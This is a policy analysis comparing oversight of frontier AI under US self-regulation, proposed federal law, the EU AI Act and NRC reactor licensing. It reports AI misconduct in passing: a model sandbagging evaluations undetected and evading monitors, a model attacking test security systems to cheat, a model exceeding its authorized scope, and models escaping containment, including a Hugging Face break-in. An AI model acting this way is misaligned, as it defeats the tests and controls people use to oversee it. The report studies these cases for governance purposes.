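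California's two auditing laws might partly survive, because the bill blocks new duties for developers but not for auditors. A requirement that auditors enroll with the state would be fairly safe, as would a voluntary certificate for developers. Victims could probably still sue a developer for negligence, since the bill exempts "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* cautions that experts disagree about what this phrase covers.

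The timing is a bigger problem. The bill sets no delay for preemption, so Illinois would lose its audit requirement as soon as the bill became law. Federal compliance audits could begin a year later. Adequacy assessments would not be due until a year after the under secretary had licensed an auditor with capacity to take on a client. An administration that licensed nobody could prevent these assessments indefinitely, and states could not require their own.

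The audit rules and the broadest limits on states in the June draft would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected even to three years, calling it "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

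LawAI argues that federal law should preempt state law only where federal rules replace it. The FRONTIER Act roughly meets this test for the subjects it covers, but not for all the companies. For example, a developer that spent $4 billion on AI over three years would never need an adequacy assessment, and no state could require one.

Security is one argument for a single national system, because separate audits for several states could give more people access to the same model. Transformer cites another argument from the policy writer Anton Leicht, who says that passing the bill would start building the federal capacity to oversee AI now instead of waiting for a better bill. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, says that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses, but that argument is weak here because the federal audits apply only to companies that spend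 at least $1 billion.

Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that protect people more than federal law does, so Illinois could require adequacy assessments from smaller developers. But if a state required audits every three months and accepted unlicensed auditors, a court might have to decide whether its law was more protective.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the end of November, Trahan had published only a summary of her revision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If H.R. 9925 lapses on January 3 along with the other bills, a new version would probably look more like her revision than the July bill, because her party will control the House.

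## The present American arrangement: developers set their own limits

No federal official has to approve an AI model before an American company trains or releases it. Each developer decides which abilities are dangerous, tests its own models for them, and judges whether its precautions are good enough. The White House has asked developers for early access to their models and for outside audits, but companies may refuse. The few binding duties come mainly from the states.

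### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy covers three AI abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

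A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter to real attackers. With such a model, for example, a gang that now needs a team of experts to break into one company might attack fifty at once.

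A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's maker doesn't know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

The High and Critical levels overlap. In December 2025, OpenAI said High models include those that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The definition of Critical differs mostly in the words "many", "all severity levels" and "without human intervention", and the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as many.

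OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group uses both scores and "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it thinks a release warrants them.

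### How OpenAI classified Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model.

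OpenAI made the formal designation on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections once the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

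It is debatable whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's decision looks reasonable and fairly cautious, but another company with the same results could have defended calling the model High.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In a test of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The framework calls for a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the post doesn't give one, so readers can't tell how narrowly Astra's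 91.5% refusal rate passed.

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. OpenAI can argue that this complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also decides whether the safeguards it specifies are adequate, and it had already concluded that it could continue by the time it officially called Astra Critical.

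OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with a program for defenders planned for later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may mistakenly interrupt other customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Outsiders could check only parts of this. The maintainers of V8 can confirm the two new flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with the cybersecurity filters off, but its results came out after the release. A researcher with an ordinary account can't repeat the most important tests, because the public version should refuse them. The framework also lets OpenAI summarize or redact what it publishes about its safeguards.

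OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and Astra otherwise broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol. Still, the finding is a serious problem for a policy that relies on tests to classify models.

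### Why a company can move its own line

A company's safety policy is normally not a promise to any specific party. The public usually can't sue over it, so the managers who wrote it can change it.

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its risk levels to two and moved persuasion out of its risk framework, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. A model unusually good at swaying voters would no longer be rated High or Critical for that ability. The company said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that the two lower levels it removed had played no practical part in its work. Its reason for removing the levels is convincing, but its reason for moving persuasion is weaker because OpenAI also wrote the definition.

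Under another clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

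Anthropic has gone further by dropping a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise was originally part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, but was removed in version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

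Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition weakens the promise when it would matter most, because companies in a close race have the strongest reason to skimp on safety. OpenAI's written promise to halt looks stricter, but managers at both companies decide whether to stop.

Some freedom to revise these policies is useful. Companies wrote the first versions in 2023, before anyone had built models like Astra, and a threshold based on a bad guess should change. But the same freedom lets a company change a threshold just before a model would cross it.

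### What the federal government adds

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that invites developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies for review 30 days before release. He had planned to sign a similar order on May 21 but withdrew it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signed order protects confidential information and lets developers work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

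The review concentrates on cybersecurity and national security (Axios, *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026), so a model that deceives its users might attract little attention unless it could also hack. The government has not published the framework its reviewers use. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes objections from smaller developers, who would find it hard to prepare for a standard they cannot read.

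The review may be less voluntary than it sounds, because a company that wants federal contracts could find it hard to decline the review. But the order does not make it illegal to release a model without one, so the arrangement falls well short of licensing.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Trump calling the accord "morally binding". The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

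The companies accepted their first deadlines on December 3. They agreed to form an internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord nonbinding. Each company will hire its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have. The auditor also won't need the license that the FRONTIER Act would require for assessing whether safeguards are adequate.

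The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, oversees this work. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, so the report is due around February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It's unclear what the force could do to a company that ignored the warning, since a presidential task force cannot create fines or licenses.

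Clayton may let the industry set up its own standards body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. The SEC supervises FINRA, the brokers' organization that Demis Hassabis wants to copy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government and others to take part. FINRA is an example, because the SEC can overrule it. An AI standards body would have no such supervisor unless Congress created one.

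### Which duties someone can enforce

California has the most important binding rules. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

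OpenAI's official document for California is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework. Its top level for cyberattacks is defined in almost the same words as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises in the California document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, so California would probably have trouble enforcing it directly. However, the attorney general might be able to sue if OpenAI falsely claimed to have kept that promise.

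New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and allow penalties of up to $3 million, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Duty | Source | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until safeguards are ready | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's own management and board |
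| Submit a model for review before release | June executive order | Nobody |
| Hire an external auditor | White House accord | Nobody |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California's SB 53 | California's attorney general |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general |

California also requires incident reports, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI could argue that its hacking test was such an evaluation.

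The federal government has been trying to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws. The department has made it part of a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on November 5, 2026. The new task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign governments and fraudsters, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It could help prosecute someone who used Astra to rob a bank and also sue California over the rules that apply to Astra's developer.

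### The case for and against self-regulation

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It can test versions that refuse nothing, examine copies saved during training, and read the model's reasoning. It can also act quickly. OpenAI went from its first public warning about Astra to the formal designation in 25 days. Speed matters because OpenAI's models improved from 27% on one set of hacking exercises in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

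Developers also need no license, so a president can't withhold one to punish a company whose chief executive criticized him, and an understaffed agency can't delay a useful product for a year by failing to answer an application. A developer can restrict a model on suspicion alone, as OpenAI did on August 7, whereas a regulator might have to defend the same decision in court.

An obvious objection is that the company judges its own product. The executives who accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations also need revenue. A delayed release costs them money immediately, while the harm from a bad release may never happen or may fall on strangers. An expert quoted by Axios pointed out that developers also have a financial incentive to "trumpet their capabilities". Calling a model Critical can promote it as well as warn about it. The expert concluded that the government needs to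 be able to evaluate models itself, which seems right whether a company is tempted to understate or overstate a model's danger.

Self-regulation also does little to restrain the least careful developer. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic always made good decisions, a rival could set a much higher threshold for what counts as too dangerous, or publish the weights of a model that those two companies would have restricted.

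Both sides can cite GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Less than four weeks before that report, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope.

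Defenders can say that the arrangement worked. The company found a fault that outsiders would have had trouble finding. Companies are reluctant to give up a flagship product, but this one did so without being ordered to, and probably sooner than an agency would have acted.

Critics can reply that nobody else could have stopped the release. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its instructions, or what rate OpenAI would accept. The company could also change its mind if a competitor released something better. It made this decision a few months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another runaway model would have been especially embarrassing. Withholding a model would be harder if it failed by a small margin, in a year without such an incident, while a rival was taking OpenAI's customers. Shelving a public release also doesn't by itself stop a company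 from using the model internally.

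## The European Union: an AI Office with a scientific panel

The European Union already has a public AI regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its panel of 60 outside scientists can warn it that a model is dangerous, but the Commission decides what to do. A company can release a model without waiting for the panel or the Commission.

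### How a model enters the strictest class

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers risks that come from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and could spread widely, for example by damaging public health, security or fundamental rights. This is about as vague as "most domains" in the Sanders-Casar bill, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

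The Sanders-Casar pause would make a developer stop at the same threshold, while the EU only requires the developer to tell the Commission and take on extra duties. Lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, start at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a company that plans to train a model with 3×10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. Companies reserve their chips long before a big training run, so the deadline will often pass before training ends. The Commission should therefore learn about a new model much earlier than the Energy Department would under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If a company doesn't notify the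 Commission, the Commission can still put the model in the class when it finds out.

The company can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, but the argument must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer whose expensive model turned out worse than its rivals' old ones could submit the test scores. A developer whose model can write malicious code but usually refuses would have a weaker case, because the refusals don't remove the capability. The Commission judges the argument. If the evidence is too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, so the developer bears the burden of proof, as it does with a license.

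The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. The law presumes a large market impact once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could use this power on a model like DeepSeek's V3, which fell below the line. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

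Whether a model belongs to the class depends partly on how it compares with other models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the class should contain the most advanced models of the moment, and membership may change as society adapts to stronger AI. This makes sense for hacking, since software companies can fix the flaws that an older model can find. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic in 2026 will probably still be able to in 2030, when it may be far from the frontier.

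### Changing the number without a new law

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers in an existing law. It consults experts from the member countries and then sends the rule to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The rule takes effect unless either body objects within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time.

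If developers learned to train dangerous models with a fifth of the compute, the Commission could lower its compute threshold within a few months, without the legislative vote that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require. But it could also raise the threshold to please the industry, and some models would then fall below it without having become any safer.

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", and the Commission decides when that is. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated July 27, 2026, although the EU had just amended other parts of the law.

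### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. According to the European Commission's (2025) call for candidates, its tasks include advising on tests and on which models belong in the class, and alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. Members serve for 24 months and can be reappointed. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, at most three members may come from any one country, and most work at universities. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

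The Act's rules on conflicts of interest are much more specific than anything the sponsors have published about the Sanders-Casar advisory board. Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of every AI developer and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Each member must also publish a declaration of interests. Industry gives its views through a separate Advisory Forum, which also includes academics and campaign groups, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

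Some indirect ties to developers remain. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and needs developers' cooperation to continue such work. Disclosing this tie is probably better than excluding him, since few people know how to catch a model deceiving its testers. The country limit also makes it harder to recruit experts, because frontier AI expertise is concentrated in the United States and Britain.

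The panel is less protected from the Commission than from the companies. The Commission chose all 60 members and can decline to reappoint them after two years. A member who embarrassed the Commission by pressing for action against an American company might not get a second term.

### What happens after a qualified alert

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*.

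SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert. With 60 members, that means 31. This protects developers from alerts backed by only a few scientists, but the members have other jobs and may take a while to agree, while a model that has escaped from a test can do a lot of damage within days.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter raised in an alert, after informing the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member countries. The Commission does not have to act on the alert. It also does not have to explain a decision to do nothing, so the panel has less leverage than the EPA's science committee has under the Clean Air Act. The public might not learn of the alert, because the panel sends it through a secure channel and its members have signed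 confidentiality declarations.

The Commission can also open an assessment or designate a model on its own initiative, so an alert gives it no new power. But an alert makes inaction riskier for officials, who would struggle to explain why they ignored a written warning from 31 experts if the model later caused a disaster.

The panel can test models that are open to the public, but it cannot demand documents from a developer and can only ask the Commission to request them. This limit matters most for models that a company uses only internally, because the scientists may know nothing about such models unless the company or the Commission tells them.

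### Release first, enforcement afterward

The AI Act does not create a license for general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but developers don't need a passing result, or any result, to release them.

The developer must test its model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a code of practice and promised to meet these duties by following it. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework.

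But the code lets each company define its own risk levels and decide how much risk is acceptable. The company sends its reasoning to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. So the Commission decides which models get close attention, while the developer is the first to decide whether a model is safe enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, thinks a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act contains no such rule, so a company may release a model with dangerous capabilities if it judges its safeguards sufficient, as OpenAI did with Astra.

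The Commission can then disagree. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's powers, which range from asking questions to ordering a model's removal from the market.

| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers from the developer |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to test it, with access that can include the source code |
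| Corrective measures | Require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk |
| Market restriction | Limit, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| Fine | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The percentage applies once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. That would be a serious loss, but the company might still profit from releasing the model and risking the fine. Losing the European market would usually be worse for the company than the fine.

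A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The AI Office works for the Commission, whose members also negotiate trade with the United States, and it has no independent board or fixed-term commissioners of its own. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the office "political backing" and "operational independence", according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

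### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives August 29, but Mätzler's firm represents developers before the office and probably saw the letters. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

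Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright and training data, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

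The ten safety requests are the best available clue to how many developers have models in the systemic-risk class. The number of models is probably higher, because a company can have several on sale at once. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of these models, though the Commission may leave out trade secrets.

The panel's first prominent task concerned the summer's break-ins. It met Virkkunen on October 9 to discuss loss of control, self-improving AI and whether humans can still monitor what models do. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*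 (Uuk, 2026) notes that the office also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. OpenAI had reported that problem with Astra.

These are good questions, and no American agency had a clear power to demand the answers. But nearly four months after its powers began, the Commission was still collecting information. Its account of the panel's November 23 meeting, the first in person, mentions no qualified alert, designation or fine. The members spent the afternoon deciding what their initial work should cover. This pace is normal for a new regulator but slow compared with model development. OpenAI announced Astra, released it and began planning its successor within about two months.

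### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised doubts about whether the Act applies to the break-ins. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, say this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected while companies test their models.

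The Commission rejects that. An official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The Commission's position is strongest for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the company tested it again, because the developer's duty to manage its risks continues after release. It is weaker for the research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, because the Commission would have to persuade a court that a model can enter the market by breaking into someone's servers. OpenAI could add that the July break-in happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, though the duties had applied since August 2025. The Commission could avoid the dispute by asking Parliament and the Council to amend the definition,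 but that would take much longer than a delegated act.

### Staff and access to the models

The AI Office has about 125 employees, The New Indian Express reported. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to study one or two frontier models closely, but not to check the claims of ten developers that release new models every few months.

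An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk summarizes, points out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify a company's compute use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The office has started to prepare by asking experts, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, for advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means tests by people who work inside the developer.

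American law can also keep the EU from testing a model. After US export control orders, it took the EU months to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but a fine is a poor remedy if the company's own government has forbidden it to cooperate. The Commission could keep such a model off the European market, but it could not stop the developer from using the model in the United States, from where an escaped agent could still reach European computers.

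## Nuclear power: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its safety committee

An American utility cannot build or operate a nuclear power plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives permission. The NRC can therefore keep a reactor from being built by doing nothing, whereas the European Commission has to act to get a dangerous AI model off the market. The Sanders-Casar bill would put AI developers in roughly the same position as utilities.

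### How a reactor gets its license

A company can apply for a construction permit first and an operating license later, or for one license that covers both. The application, often thousands of pages long, describes the design, the site and the accidents the company has analyzed. NRC engineers check the analysis, repeat some of the calculations and send the company questions. They then write a safety evaluation, while other staff assess the environmental effects.

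The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, reviews the same application and reports separately to the commissioners. Before construction can start, the law requires a hearing even if nobody objects, so that someone other than the staff examines the staff's work. Opponents can also ask for a hearing on a specific technical or environmental complaint. The NRC generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles of a proposed reactor have enough at stake to take part. An AI law would need a different rule for who can take part, because an AI model has no fixed location from which to measure distance.

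The commissioners then vote. The U.S. Code provides for five commissioners and calls the NRC an independent regulatory commission. The losing side can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court. The president has no vote, but Trump fired one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, he could probably fire another without cause.

The applicant has to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which does not require eliminating all risk. Congress never defined "adequate protection" and left its meaning to the regulator's technical judgment, much as the Sanders-Casar bill would leave the tests for superintelligence to a cabinet secretary.

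### The safety committee

The reactor committee is the closest American model for the advisory board in the Sanders-Casar bill. Under *42 USC 2039*, the Commission appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. They advise on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. Members normally serve no more than three terms, according to the NRC's *ACRS Membership*, and their fields range from metallurgy to digital control systems.

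Another section of the law requires the committee to report on every application to build or operate a power reactor, and to publish the report except for classified parts. Congress added this duty in 1957 after a dispute about the Fermi reactor near Detroit. In June 1956 the committee, which had not yet been established by statute, warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, issued a construction permit two months later and at first withheld the warning. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody outside the plant was hurt, so the accident gave some support to both the committee's worry and the AEC's confidence.

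The committee can criticize more easily because it has to write a letter about every reactor, whether or not it has concerns. Its letters are public, including the critical ones. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, needs 31 votes to send a confidential alert, which is an unusual and rather hostile step.

The Commission can reject the committee's advice, but the committee has changed important decisions. In January 1987 the NRC staff proposed a plan for applying the agency's new safety goals. The committee called the plan unsuitable and recommended using the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, rather than to judge particular plants. It also wanted a hierarchy of objectives leading from the general goals down to the performance of a plant's equipment. That November the Commission backed the committee and told the staff to write a new plan, according to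 the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

The committee did less well in 1990, when it wanted the commissioners to state more prominently in the goals that safety depends on how well people run a plant. The commissioners agreed but thought the existing wording already implied this, so they left it unchanged, and the committee had no way to appeal.

### How "safe enough" became a number

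For its first two decades, the American nuclear industry had no accepted way to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. Regulators assumed that severe accidents could happen and required several layers of protection, including a strong containment building and sites away from cities. More than 50 power reactors were running when the NRC published its first full study of accident probabilities in October 1975.

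The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 made the old approach harder to defend. The safety committee recommended numerical goals in May 1979 and sent the Commission a trial set in October 1980. The Commission held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, then published a proposal for comment in 1982. It tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final policy in August 1986.

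The choice of number was partly political. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, suggested an upper limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, a risk people accept in everyday life. The committee instead compared reactors with coal. It estimated that pollution from generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours with coal, somewhat more than a large reactor produces in a year, would kill between 10 and 200 people. For the same amount of electricity from a nuclear plant, it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than 2.

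The Commission based its safety goal on the risks that a plant's neighbors already face. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The NRC has traditionally estimated that those other accidents kill about 5 of every 10,000 people a year.

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000

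The goal therefore limits the risk to 1 in 2 million per year. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant that just meets it, the plant would cause one prompt death among them every 2,000 years on average. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the existing cancer risk, or about 2 in a million per year. Together, the two limits are about 40 times stricter than Starr's.

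White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, shows how much the safety goal depends on which accidental deaths are counted. The figure of 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people comes from the 1970s, when cars caused about half of them. By 2022 the rate had risen to 6.8 per 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Using the newer figure would raise the permitted risk from reactors by 36%. White suggests leaving overdoses out, since the policy refers to accidents to which people are "generally exposed". That is sensible, but it is a judgment about the goal's purpose that measurement cannot settle.

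### From the neighbor to the reactor

Engineers cannot observe a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, so the NRC translates the goal into limits on the plant. It took the data from a detailed study of the Surry plant in Virginia. The NRC based its calculation on a severe release that happens before people can evacuate, in which a person nearby had about a 3% chance of dying promptly. Dividing the permitted risk by that chance gives the permitted frequency of such releases.

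(5/10,000,000) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7/100,000 per year

The NRC rounded this down to 1 in 100,000 a year to be cautious. A similar calculation for cancer gives a limit of 5 in 10,000 a year on the chance of serious damage to the reactor core, which the agency rounded down to 1 in 10,000.

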